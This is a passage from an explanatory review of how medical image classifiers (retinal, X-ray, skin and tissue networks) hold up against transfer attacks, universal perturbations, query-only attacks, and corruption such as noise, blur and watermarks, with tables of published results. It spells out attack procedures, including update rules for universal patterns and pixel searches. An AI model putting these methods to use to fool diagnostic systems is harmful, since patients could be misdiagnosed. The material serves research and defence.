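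Networks that learn the same task from similar images tend to agree more often than chance. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites earlier measurements in which the class boundaries of different networks were, on average, closer to each other than to the images. A change that pushes an image across one network's boundary will therefore often push it across another's.

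### Architecture, starting weights and training data

Bortsova's group tested what a surrogate network must have in common with its target for an attack to transfer. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 on three tasks: detecting retinopathy of grade 2 or worse in the Kaggle photographs, labelling the findings in ChestX-ray14, and detecting lymph node metastases in small patches of microscope images. Each architecture served as both surrogate and target, and the attacker could not query the target.

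The researchers used FGSM and 20-step PGD attacks with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6/255. This was the largest change that still looked subtle to them on all three kinds of image. To check that the damage did not come from noise alone, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation. The shuffled versions lowered average performance by at most one percentage point.

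The table shows the area under the ROC curve, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. Random guessing would score 50%. A score of 0% on the retinal photographs means the target gave every healthy eye a higher probability of disease than every diseased eye.

| Architectures | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
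|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| No attack | Random | – | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0% | 31% | 61% |
| Same | Random | Random | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 80% | 55% | 71% |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| Different | Random | Random | 55% | 64% | 71% |
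| Different | Random | ImageNet | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 86% | 59% | 75% |

On retinal photographs, shared pretraining helped the attacker more than a shared architecture did. Two networks with different architectures but ImageNet weights were more vulnerable to each other's attacks (24%) than two networks with the same architecture and random weights (44%). On chest X-rays, the two pairs were about equally vulnerable, and on lymph node tissue, pretraining made transfer attacks less effective.

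Pretraining affected transfer more on tasks where it also improved clean performance more. Clean performance rose by eight points on retinal photographs, three on X-rays and none on tissue. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network that gains more from ImageNet also keeps more of what it learned there, and so shares more with other pretrained networks. Three tasks are too few to establish this. Identical starting weights cannot fully explain the effect, because Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 have different weights even when both are pretrained on ImageNet.

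PGD lost its usual advantage over FGSM in these tests. On retinal photographs, the targets' accuracy averaged 44% under FGSM and 56% under PGD. On the other two tasks the attacks were about equally effective. PGD probably fits its many small steps to details of the surrogate that the target does not share.

The group also divided the patients into two halves, trained each target on one half, and trained surrogates on the same half, the other half, or half of the other half. All these networks started from random weights.

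| Surrogate's training images | Architectures | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | Same | 44% | 48% | 41% |
| Other patients, about as many images | Same | 56% | 56% | 67% |
| Other patients, half as many images | Same | 75% | 59% | 65% |
| Same as the target's | Different | 55% | 64% | 71% |
| Other patients, about as many images | Different | 66% | 65% | 74% |
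| Other patients, half as many images | Different | 80% | 69% | 71% |

Training the surrogate on different patients from the same dataset weakened the attack on retinal photographs about as much as using a different architecture. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier medical studies of transfer, including Finlayson's in 2018 and *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, had all trained the surrogate and target on the same data. The 0.01% accuracy that Finlayson reported on attacked retinal photographs is therefore close to a best case for the attacker.

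Private data gave less protection to pretrained networks. In a further test, the targets were trained on only 3,906 retinal photographs and the surrogates on 39,028 photographs of other patients. A pretrained target's score fell from 88% to 13% when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 45% when it did not. Targets with random starting weights barely changed, but they had scored only 61% before the attack. On lymph node tissue, targets with random starting weights did at least as well as pretrained ones, scoring 81% before the attack and 78% after it, compared with 79% and 73%.

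### Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 as targets

Bortsova's group found that neither of their two architectures, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, was consistently more robust, since the result depended on the task and the surrogate. On retinal photographs, Inception v3 was more vulnerable when surrogate and target shared an architecture, but DenseNet-121 was slightly more vulnerable when they didn't. On chest X-rays, Inception v3 did worse on average, though not when the networks were pretrained. On tissue images, DenseNet-121 did slightly worse in most tests. When surrogate and target were trained on data from different patients, the differences between the architectures were small on all three tasks.

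In Su and colleagues' study of ImageNet networks, DenseNet-121 resisted attacks transferred from Inception v3 better than Inception v3 resisted attacks transferred from DenseNet-121. The medical results did not consistently show this pattern.

A larger comparison on everyday photographs shows how much a ranking can depend on the surrogate, the network used to compute the attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked ImageNet networks at a budget of 16/255. Two ordinarily trained targets, ResNet152 and MobileNetV3-Large, had almost the same clean accuracy, at 72.80% and 73.05%. Attacks computed on DenseNet121 reduced them to similar accuracies, 17.30% and 18.60%, but attacks computed on EfficientNet-B0 reduced ResNet152 to 16.35% and MobileNetV3-Large to only 5.35%.

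MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet have similar building blocks, which may explain the difference. Attacks from MobileNetV3's predecessor, MobileNetV2, left it at 21.30%, so an architecture's name is a poor guide to which surrogates will work. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that a low success rate may result from a mismatch between surrogate and target rather than from the target's robustness.

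### Public weights as a shared weakness

If pretrained networks keep much of what they learned from ImageNet, an attacker may not need a medical surrogate. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested this on networks fine-tuned from public models. Attacks computed on the public model alone generally worked better than those computed on surrogates built with limited knowledge of how the target had been fine-tuned. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports 352 networks from 21 families of public models, fine-tuned in four ways on four datasets.

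Studies in other fields report similar results. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes an attack that alters an image to strongly activate a single neuron in the public network. The attack requires no knowledge of the target's task or training data, yet it lowered the accuracy of unseen fine-tuned networks by 48% on one set of overhead images and 60% on another. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies networks that process brain recordings, points out that many private systems may be built on the same public model and would then share its weaknesses.

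None of these experiments used the medical images discussed here. Together with the retinal results, though, they suggest that an attacker who correctly guesses that a hospital fine-tuned a public ResNet-50 knows a good deal about the resulting model, even if the hospital keeps it secret.

### Whether an unusual architecture hides a classifier

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider customised architectures, random starting weights and private training data, and disclose little about the design. They would keep the evaluation methods public so that others can check that the system is safe. They recommend these measures only in addition to explicit defences, and only if performance does not suffer much.

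Their own results give a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose a hospital follows the advice, and the attacker has to use another architecture and other patients' images. If both networks start from random weights, the attack lowers the hospital's score from 86% to 66% on retinal photographs, from 75% to 65% on chest X-rays and from 87% to 74% on tissue. When the two networks had different architectures but both used ImageNet weights and the same training data, the attack lowered the score to 24% on retinal photographs, 50% on chest X-rays and 75% on tissue. The precautions make a large difference on retinal photographs, although they lower the score on clean images by eight points, and almost no difference on tissue.

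The architecture contributes only part of that benefit. When both networks were pretrained and had the same training data, changing the surrogate's architecture raised the target's score by 24 points on retinal photographs, 19 on X-rays and 14 on tissue. A less well-known design than Inception v3 or DenseNet-121 might have less in common with any surrogate. But it is also less likely to have public pretrained weights, and some of its apparent protection could come from their absence.

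An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can also look for a surrogate whose attacks transfer widely. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates. Attacks computed on ordinarily trained networks reduced the average accuracy of eight ordinary targets from 78.3% to 32.9%, while those computed on adversarially trained networks reduced it to 26.6%. The group's maps of influential pixels may explain the difference. The adversarially trained network relied on whole parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which other networks are more likely to use too, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. The attack budget in these tests was about six times that in the medical tests, so the accuracies are not comparable.

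*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* concludes that hiding both the network and its data is not enough against an attacker who can submit images and observe the results. A company that runs its own copy of a classifier can do this as often as it likes.

### A reported advantage for ResNet50

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, the 2026 comparison of seven networks on four medical datasets, seems to show a clear difference between architectures. Depending on the surrogate, transfer attacks succeeded in 72.0% to 73.5% of cases against ResNet50, the hardest target of the four convolutional networks, and in 81.2% to 82.4% against Inception v3, the easiest.

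But, as with the preprint's white-box results, the researchers had not fine-tuned the networks, and they counted errors the networks made before the attack as successful attacks. The transfer rates also changed little as the attack budget rose sixteenfold, with the average against convolutional networks going from 75.5% to 79.0%.

By a rough calculation, an untrained final layer would give almost the same figure with no attack. On average, it would mislabel 86% of images in the skin dataset, 89% in the tissue dataset, which has nine classes, and 80% in the retinal dataset, which has five. Each chest X-ray can show several findings, and if the researchers scored each finding as a yes-or-no question, about half the answers would be wrong. The average over the four datasets would then be 76%. The success rate on the X-rays alone was 52.8%, which is also close to the estimate for that dataset.

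Each target's success rate varied by no more than 1.5 points across surrogates, whereas in Awad's experiments the choice of surrogate changed MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy by as much as 21 points. The narrow ranges across surrogates also suggest that the success rates reflect existing errors, which would depend on the target but hardly at all on the surrogate.

Chance could also explain the nine-point gap between ResNet50 and Inception v3. About 67% of the images in the skin dataset show ordinary moles. A network whose untrained final layer happened to favour "mole" would mislabel a third of the images, while one that favoured any other class would mislabel at least 89%. That difference alone would shift the average over four datasets by 14 points. Reporting each network's accuracy before the attack would show whether chance explains the gap.

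The preprint also found that an attack combining gradients from several networks had a transfer success rate of 92.3%, close to its white-box rate of 93.4%. According to the preprint, the attack used all the surrogates in the same family. If these included the target, the attack was partly white-box, so a small gap would be expected.

Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024), in *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, also concluded that ResNet50 was more robust. They computed attacks on a ResNet50 that detects COVID-19 in X-rays, then tested them on EfficientNet-B0. With FGSM at a budget of 0.05, ResNet50 kept 68.36% accuracy, while EfficientNet-B0 labelled every image "COVID-19" and its accuracy was 50.06%.

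This is weak evidence, because the group never attacked ResNet50 from another network. It is also odd that the attack did more harm to EfficientNet-B0 than to the network it was computed on. EfficientNet-B0 may have reacted badly to any change in the images, but the group did not test this with random noise. PGD did less damage to ResNet50 than FGSM at every budget, which usually means PGD was badly set up. The FGSM results also cover all 5,259 images in the dataset, so they must include images the networks had trained on.

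### How to build one pattern for every image

FGSM and PGD compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation saves the attacker that work, and it could even sit unchanged in the software between a scanner and a classifier. Hirano and colleagues built theirs with a simple loop. The program starts with a blank pattern ρ, picks a training image x at random and adds the pattern to it. If the network's label has already changed, the program moves on to another image. If not, it takes a small FGSM step from the altered image and adds that step to the pattern:

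ρ ← Π(ρ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x + ρ, y)))

Here η is the step size, y is the label the network gave the original image, and Π keeps the pattern within the budget. The program repeats this for up to 15 rounds. A step that helps on one image may undo progress on another, so the pattern ends up with changes that work on many images. For a targeted attack, the steps lower the loss for the label the attacker wants.

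A single pattern made to work on many images usually needs a larger perturbation budget than a change made for one image. Hirano's group used L∞ budgets of about 9.5/255 for skin photographs, 10.1/255 for chest X-rays and 15.2/255 for retinal scans, and still judged the patterns almost imperceptible.

### Fooling rates for seven architectures

The fooling rates below are for untargeted patterns under those limits. Random patterns of the same size changed between 1.8% and 15.2% of labels.

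| Network | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% |
| VGG16 | 86.4% | 74.9% | 50.0% |
| VGG19 | 87.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| ResNet50 | 87.9% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 90.3% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.9% | 73.0% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet169 | 84.2% | 72.3% | 71.3% |

Hirano and colleagues concluded that vulnerability depends very little on architecture, but they described the two VGG networks as relatively robust. On chest X-rays, the VGG networks' fooling rates were more than 20 percentage points below those of all the other networks.

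That gap does not make VGG safe for patients. The test set had 270 normal X-rays and 270 with pneumonia, and the pattern made both VGG networks label most of them "normal". Suppose a network labels all 540 correctly before the attack and labels them all normal afterwards. Only the 270 pneumonia labels change, so the fooling rate is 50%, even though the network has missed every case of pneumonia.

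Inception v3 did worse by that measure, since its rate of 79.8% means it got most X-rays wrong. But an attacker could also choose which error VGG16 made. Targeted patterns with half the L2 budget of the untargeted ones made VGG16 label 95.6% of X-rays "normal" or 95.0% "pneumonia", depending on the target.

The retinal scans have a similar ceiling. A pattern that sends every image to one of k equal-sized classes changes (k − 1)/k of the labels, or 75% for four classes. All seven networks had fooling rates between 72.3% and 74.9%. These rates may be close only because the perturbation budget was large enough to push almost every image into one class, and a smaller budget might have separated the networks. Under the L2 limit, DenseNet169's fooling rate was 50.3%, while the other six networks' rates were between 68.8% and 72.8%.

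VGG had one advantage that this arithmetic cannot explain. When Hirano's group tried to make networks classify skin photographs as melanoma, with an L2 limit of 2% of the average image norm, they succeeded on 40.4% of images with VGG16, 64.6% with VGG19, and at least 90.5% with each of the other five networks. However, a later study by the same researchers, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, reports 97.6% for VGG16 at a limit of 4%, so doubling the limit was enough to remove VGG16's advantage.

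### Universal patterns on other networks

Hirano and colleagues also tried patterns from Inception v3 on the other architectures. Under the L2 limit, the average fooling rate was about 45% on skin lesions, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. Targeted patterns did no better than the baseline. Using a different architecture seems to protect a classifier here, even though all seven networks were trained on the same images and started from ImageNet weights.

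The protection may fail once an attacker designs the pattern to transfer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, did this for seven large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into features for other programs to classify. Most such networks are vision transformers. The group computed one pattern on the network UNI2-h, chosen to make the features of altered images as unlike those of the originals as possible. They then used a simple classifier, trained on features from unaltered images, to identify nine types of tissue.

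The pattern lowered accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine equal classes. It also lowered accuracy with two networks not used to create it, from 97.23% to 25.52% for Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for Prov-Gigapath. On images from a different collection, accuracy fell by about 20%.

Wang and colleagues achieved this partly by stopping the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely. While computing it, they hid random parts of the image and randomly switched off some of the network's internal connections. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h but less to the other networks. Larger step sizes had a similar effect, with damage to UNI2-h continuing to grow while damage to the others peaked and then declined. Hirano's group took no such steps, so their low transfer rates reflect a basic method and are not an upper limit on what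 an attacker could achieve.

### Patterns made from everyday photographs

Computing a universal pattern normally takes thousands of medical images, which hospitals guard closely. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used 100,000 everyday photographs instead, converted to greyscale for the X-ray and retinal classifiers. The attacker still needed the fine-tuned network's weights. These are sometimes public, as with COVID-Net, an open-source network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) had earlier examined universal patterns against networks for that task.

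Untargeted patterns from photographs were weaker than those from medical images, but far stronger than random ones. On skin lesions, the fooling rate was about 80% for Inception v3, 70% for ResNet50 and 30% to 50% for VGG16. On retinal scans, it was 60% to 70% for ResNet50 and VGG16 and 40% to 60% for Inception v3. On chest X-rays, it was about 50% for all three networks, because the patterns made them label most images "normal".

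Targeted patterns made from ImageNet photographs usually worked about as well as those made from medical images, with some exceptions. They made Inception v3 and ResNet50 label at least 96% of skin images "melanoma", but VGG16 gave only 10.5% that label. For one retinal disease, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with Inception v3, 98.3% with VGG16 and 35.5% with ResNet50, so VGG16's resistance on skin images did not carry over to the retinal scans.

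The researchers attributed the transfer to pretraining and tested this by training Inception v3 from random weights. Patterns made from photographs then fooled it on only 50.0% of skin images and 22.2% of X-rays, even with the limit on the pattern doubled. On retinal scans the rate was still 75.3%, again the ceiling for four equal classes. Training from random weights took six times as many passes through the images. It lowered clean accuracy on skin lesions from 87.7% to 79.2% but made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Patterns made from medical images still fooled the network on 92.7% of skin images, so giving up pretraining helps mainly against attackers who have no medical images.

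### Patterns made from queries alone

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a surrogate can still build a universal pattern by trial and error. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used a program that picks a smooth wave pattern at random, adds it to the current perturbation δ or subtracts it, and submits a whole set of images with the result. If δ′ is the changed perturbation, the program keeps it only when

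Σₓ p(C(x) | x + δ′) < Σₓ p(C(x) | x + δ)

where C(x) is the label the network gave the clean image and p is its confidence in that label. The change therefore has to lower the network's total confidence in its original answers. The program makes up to 5,000 attempts. The table gives the fooling rates under both kinds of limit.

| Network | Skin lesions, L2 | Skin lesions, L∞ | Retinal scans, L2 | Retinal scans, L∞ | Chest X-rays, L2 | Chest X-rays, L∞ |
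|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 31.7% | 44.9% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| ResNet50 | 71.9% | 33.9% | 5.5% | 69.3% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| VGG16 | 76.6% | 38.9% | 40.9% | 75.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The ranking of the networks can reverse depending on whether the limit is L2 or L∞. On retinal scans, ResNet50 looks almost immune under L2, with a rate of 5.5%, but its rate is 69.3% under L∞, where Inception v3 has the lowest rate. The chest X-ray rates again level off near 50%, this time because the patterns made the networks label most images "pneumonia".

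The method requires many queries and a classifier that returns its confidence scores. With 1,000 skin images and two directions to try at each attempt, 5,000 attempts could take 10 million queries. Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any image. With only 100 skin images, which would take up to a million queries, they also got fooling rates above 50% against Inception v3 and VGG16, and about 30% against ResNet50. Limiting how many images each user can submit would make the attack much harder, whichever architecture a hospital or insurer uses.

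### Retraining against universal patterns

Hirano and colleagues tried to make Inception v3 resistant by retraining it on altered images. They computed ten universal patterns, added one at random to each image in half of the training set, and trained the network for five more passes. They then attacked the retrained network with a new pattern and repeated the whole process five times. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

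After retraining, the fooling rate of untargeted patterns with an L2 limit fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans, although the network still mislabelled about 40% of the healthy retinas. On skin lesions, the rate fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. The drop on chest X-rays, from 81.7% to 46.7%, overstates the improvement because the retrained network labelled most of the attacked X-rays "normal".

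Retraining worked better against targeted patterns. On retinal scans and chest X-rays, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to the level expected without an attack, and the network labelled most images correctly. For patterns aimed at "melanoma", the rate fell from about 95% to 30%, still three times the baseline. The network trained on a small set of fixed patterns, not on a new attack for each image, so these results are a poor guide to what full adversarial training could do for Inception v3.

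## Noise, blur, compression and other image damage

Classifiers also fail on images that nobody has attacked. Sensors add noise, patients move during a scan, technicians misfocus microscopes, and archives compress files. Researchers call this damage corruption. It would be the same whichever architecture the hospital used, whereas FGSM and PGD compute their changes from one network's input gradient.

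Some deliberate manipulations fall between ordinary image damage and gradient-based attacks. Without computing a gradient, a person can delete fine detail from an image, add a watermark, or search for a single pixel that changes the label. The literature doesn't always distinguish noise from adversarial attacks. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, for example, describes random noise as an adversarial attack and reports that various forms of it lowered the accuracy of skin classifiers, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, by up to 23.75%.

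### Why a network can resist noise but not attacks

FGSM matches the sign of each pixel's change to the input gradient, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. For n pixel values with gradients of equal size m, the typical change in the loss is

FGSM: ε × m × n
random noise: ε × m × √n

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so FGSM has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. In the earlier example, FGSM at 1/255 raised the loss by 0.59, while random noise of that size would typically raise or lower it by 0.0015.

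To match FGSM in this way, the noise would have to change each pixel by 388 steps, but pixel values span only 255. Noise or blur defeats a classifier by making large changes that hide the evidence or make the image unlike anything in the training set. The gradient at the original image poorly predicts the effect of such large changes.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure the two kinds of resistance separately. Their probabilistic robustness is the chance that a network labels an image correctly after a random change:

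R(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y]

Here f is the classifier, y is the true label, and δ is a change drawn at random from a stated range. If a network correctly labels 999 of 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray, R is about 99.9%. But the same X-ray counts as a failure in robust accuracy if an attacker can find one permitted change that flips the label.

A design change may help a model handle noise but make it more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that ResNet-50 classified noisy photographs better when its first layer had larger filters and when the images were smaller. Larger filters average over more pixels, which cancels more of the noise. Shrinking the image also cancels noise if the program smooths it first. Under PGD attacks, however, Peng and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better when it shrank the image less in its first layers.

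### How benchmarks score damage

Most benchmarks for medical image corruption follow ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially damaged photographs with five severity levels for each type of damage. Researchers train the networks on undamaged images and test them on every type and level.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, applied nine types of damage to microscope images, including defocus, JPEG compression, pen marks and air bubbles. Experts judged 257 of 270 sample images likely to occur in practice and could still recognise 245 correctly. The benchmark's main score, the corruption error, is the average error rate over all 45 combinations of type and level:

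CE = (1/45) Σ_c Σ_s E(c, s)

where E(c, s) is the error rate for damage type c at severity s. The relative corruption error divides this by the network's error rate on clean images:

rCE = CE / E(clean)

Two networks can swap places depending on which score is used, as MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 did on lymph node tissue.

| Measure | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 9.68% | 12.54% | MobileNetV2 |
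| Average error on damaged images (CE) | 26.60% | 28.84% | MobileNetV2 |
| Increase in error | 16.92 points | 16.30 points | ResNet50 |
| Damaged error ÷ clean error (rCE) | 2.75 | 2.30 | ResNet50 |

Out of 1,000 damaged images, MobileNetV2 would mislabel 266 and ResNet50 would mislabel 288. MobileNetV2's ratio is worse mainly because it made so few errors on clean images. AlexNet had the best ratio, at 1.80, but also the highest error rate on clean images, at 14.94%. The corruption error is the better measure for a hospital that wants the fewest wrong labels. Ideally, the hospital would weight it by how often each kind of damage occurs there, because the benchmark gives severe blur and slight compression equal weight.

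The word "relative" has another meaning in the larger benchmark by Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*. For each type of damage, they divide a network's increase in error by AlexNet's increase, then average the ratios:

rBE_c = Σ_s [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_Alex(c, s) − E_Alex(clean)]

They also report BE, which compares the total error with AlexNet's without subtracting the clean error. The "B" stands for balanced, meaning every class counts equally, however many images it has. AlexNet gets 100 on both scores, and lower is better.

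Averaging ratios can make a network look worse than AlexNet even when it loses less accuracy overall. Suppose AlexNet loses 1 point under one type of damage and 30 under another, while a second network loses 3 and 20. The second network has lost less in total (23 points against 31), but its average ratio is 183, compared with AlexNet's 100.

### Results for ResNet, MobileNet and related networks

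MedMNIST-C covers 12 datasets and nine kinds of imaging, each with its own types of damage. For example, it adds dark corners and overlaid characters to skin photographs, and speckle noise to ultrasound images. Di Salvo and colleagues fine-tuned five networks pretrained on ImageNet on each dataset. The table shows the averages.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, damaged | BE | rBE |
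|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 | 59.9 |

VGG16 scores better than AlexNet on BE but worse on rBE. Di Salvo and colleagues describe VGG16's drop in performance as severe, but it lost 14.6 points on average, less than AlexNet's 15.8. This contradiction probably comes from averaging ratios.

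ResNet50 came last on both scores, and the group noted that this goes against the results on ImageNet-C. But ResNet50 also did worse than the much older AlexNet on clean images. All five networks had the same optimiser and learning rate, which may have suited ResNet50 badly. The noise results also don't fit the idea that large first-layer filters protect a network. VGG16, whose filters are all 3 × 3, had a BE of 87 on noise, compared with 110 for ResNet50, which starts with 7 × 7 filters.

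The microscope benchmark by Zhang, Sun and colleagues includes MobileNetV2 and more versions of ResNet. Its cervical cell images have six classes, and its lymph node images have two.

| Network | Lymph node, clean error | Lymph node, damaged | Cervical cells, clean error | Cervical cells, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10.34% | 23.16% | 13.51% | 30.24% |
| ResNet18 | 11.12% | 24.84% | 13.23% | 30.48% |
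| ResNet34 | 11.22% | 23.60% | 12.92% | 28.38% |
| ResNet50 | 12.54% | 28.84% | 12.96% | 31.61% |
| ResNet101 | 12.00% | 25.15% | 13.25% | 29.64% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68% | 26.60% | 12.81% | 30.24% |
| ShuffleNet | 13.53% | 26.15% | 14.53% | 32.91% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.76% | 26.19% | 12.96% | 30.51% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 10.39% | 24.89% | 12.56% | 26.36% |

Damage roughly doubled the error rate of every network. The differences between designs were smaller and followed no simple pattern. MobileNetV2 did better than ResNet50 on both kinds of damaged image but worse than ResNet34 and ResNet101, so these results do not show that either family is more robust.

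Model rankings also change with the type of tissue. In *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated up to 21 faults in preparing and scanning slides, such as overstaining, cracks and poor exposure. With AlexNet's error set at 100, VGG16 and ResNet18 had nearly equal errors on lymph node tissue, at 55.4 and 55.0. On colon tissue, VGG16's error was 61.7 and ResNet18's was 98.0.

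*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a malaria study, found that the networks' ranking depended on the type of noise. ResNet-18 made no errors with up to 5% of pixels affected by salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, while MobileNet made none only up to 3%. MobileNetV3 did best under Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel slightly, though its accuracy fell to 96% even at the lowest noise level. The test used only 50 images per class, all of which the network had labelled correctly before the noise was added.

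The type of damage can matter far more than the network. On colon tissue, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao found that probabilistic robustness under motion blur was 40.20% for ResNet-18 and 40.74% for ResNet-50. Under changes in colour saturation, it was 77.03% and 76.89%. ResNet-50 was clearly ahead only under defocus (72.32% against 66.03%) and in one of the two brightness tests (67.91% against 62.84%).

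Blur is often the most harmful kind of damage, and JPEG compression among the least. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, blurring X-rays reduced a wrist fracture detection network's accuracy by 5% to 12% more than other damage of similar measured image quality. The network was still 90% accurate when the X-rays were compressed by up to 70%. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, blur that pathologists considered tolerable made a classifier miss 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches. The classifier's performance remained stable under all but the strongest compression.

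Rulers and ink marks in photographs can also cause problems for skin classifiers. When Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022), in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, added these to every test image, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34 and by 0.011 for Mask R-CNN, which also outlines the lesion. The changes became significant only when at least 40% of the images had marks. Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, found that damage affected all four convolutional networks they tested. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, simple changes such as rotating the photograph produced wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions.

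None of these benchmarks reports figures for Inception v3 or Xception. Kügler and colleagues tested both, along with ResNet and MobileNet, on skin marked with dots and lines in pen or acrylic paint. The later papers that mention this experiment do not give its results by architecture.

### Removing fine detail

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, tested Inception v3 on images with some information removed. Their program describes an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The weights are called the image's moments. The program then rebuilds the image without the higher-order moments, which carry the finest detail. It uses neither the network's gradient nor its output.

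For an X-ray of 299 × 299 pixels, stopping at order 80 keeps 81 × 81 moments, or about 7% of the total. The resulting image still scored 91% on a standard measure of visual similarity to the original. The table shows accuracy on 365 X-rays in three classes.

| Network | Clean | Order 120 | Order 80 | Order 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | 97.26% | 94.25% | 86.58% | 60.00% |
| DenseNet201 | 99.18% | 96.90% | 82.74% | 53.97% |
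| Inception v3 | 93.97% | 89.04% | 81.10% | 40.55% |
| DenseNet169 | 97.26% | 89.59% | 69.32% | 33.15% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.81% | 80.55% | 56.16% | 42.47% |

At order 80, MobileNetV2 lost almost 42 points, while Inception v3 lost 13 and Inception-ResNet 11. MobileNetV2 seems to rely more on fine detail in these X-rays. But DenseNet169 did worse than MobileNetV2 at order 40, so the ranking depends on how much detail is missing.

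On microscope images of breast cancer, MobileNetV2 had the highest accuracy before the manipulation (85.00%) and at order 160 (75.00%). At order 80 it had 53.33%, while the other models had between 46.67% and 58.33%. The test set contained only 60 images, so each image changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Watermarks

Hospitals can use digital watermarks, which change an image's pixels, to hide patient details in the image or to detect tampering. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, measured the effect on three networks. On chest X-rays, the lightest watermark they tried, 100 bits at a strength of 50, lowered each network's accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The table shows accuracy with a watermark of 1,000 bits.

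| Network | No watermark | Strength 100 | Strength 200 | Strength 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 96.2% | 94.4% | 90.3% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet169 | 95.9% | 91.5% | 85.0% | 80.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.8% | 88.1% | 82.1% | 78.7% |

MobileNetV2 was again the weakest, and on CT scans even the lightest watermark lowered its accuracy by 12.2%. Apostolidis and Papakostas suggest that the model's small number of weights may be the reason, but they did not test the effect of size separately.

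These figures overstate the harm from routine watermarking. For each strength and message length, the researchers tried 81 positions in the image and reported only the one that lowered accuracy most. A hospital that chose a position without considering the classifier would usually do less damage. An attacker could run the same search, but would need to see the classifier's outputs.

### Changing one to three pixels

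Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, also searched using the classifier's output. Their program starts with 100 random candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and new value. It creates new candidates by taking one existing candidate and adding half the difference between two others:

new = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

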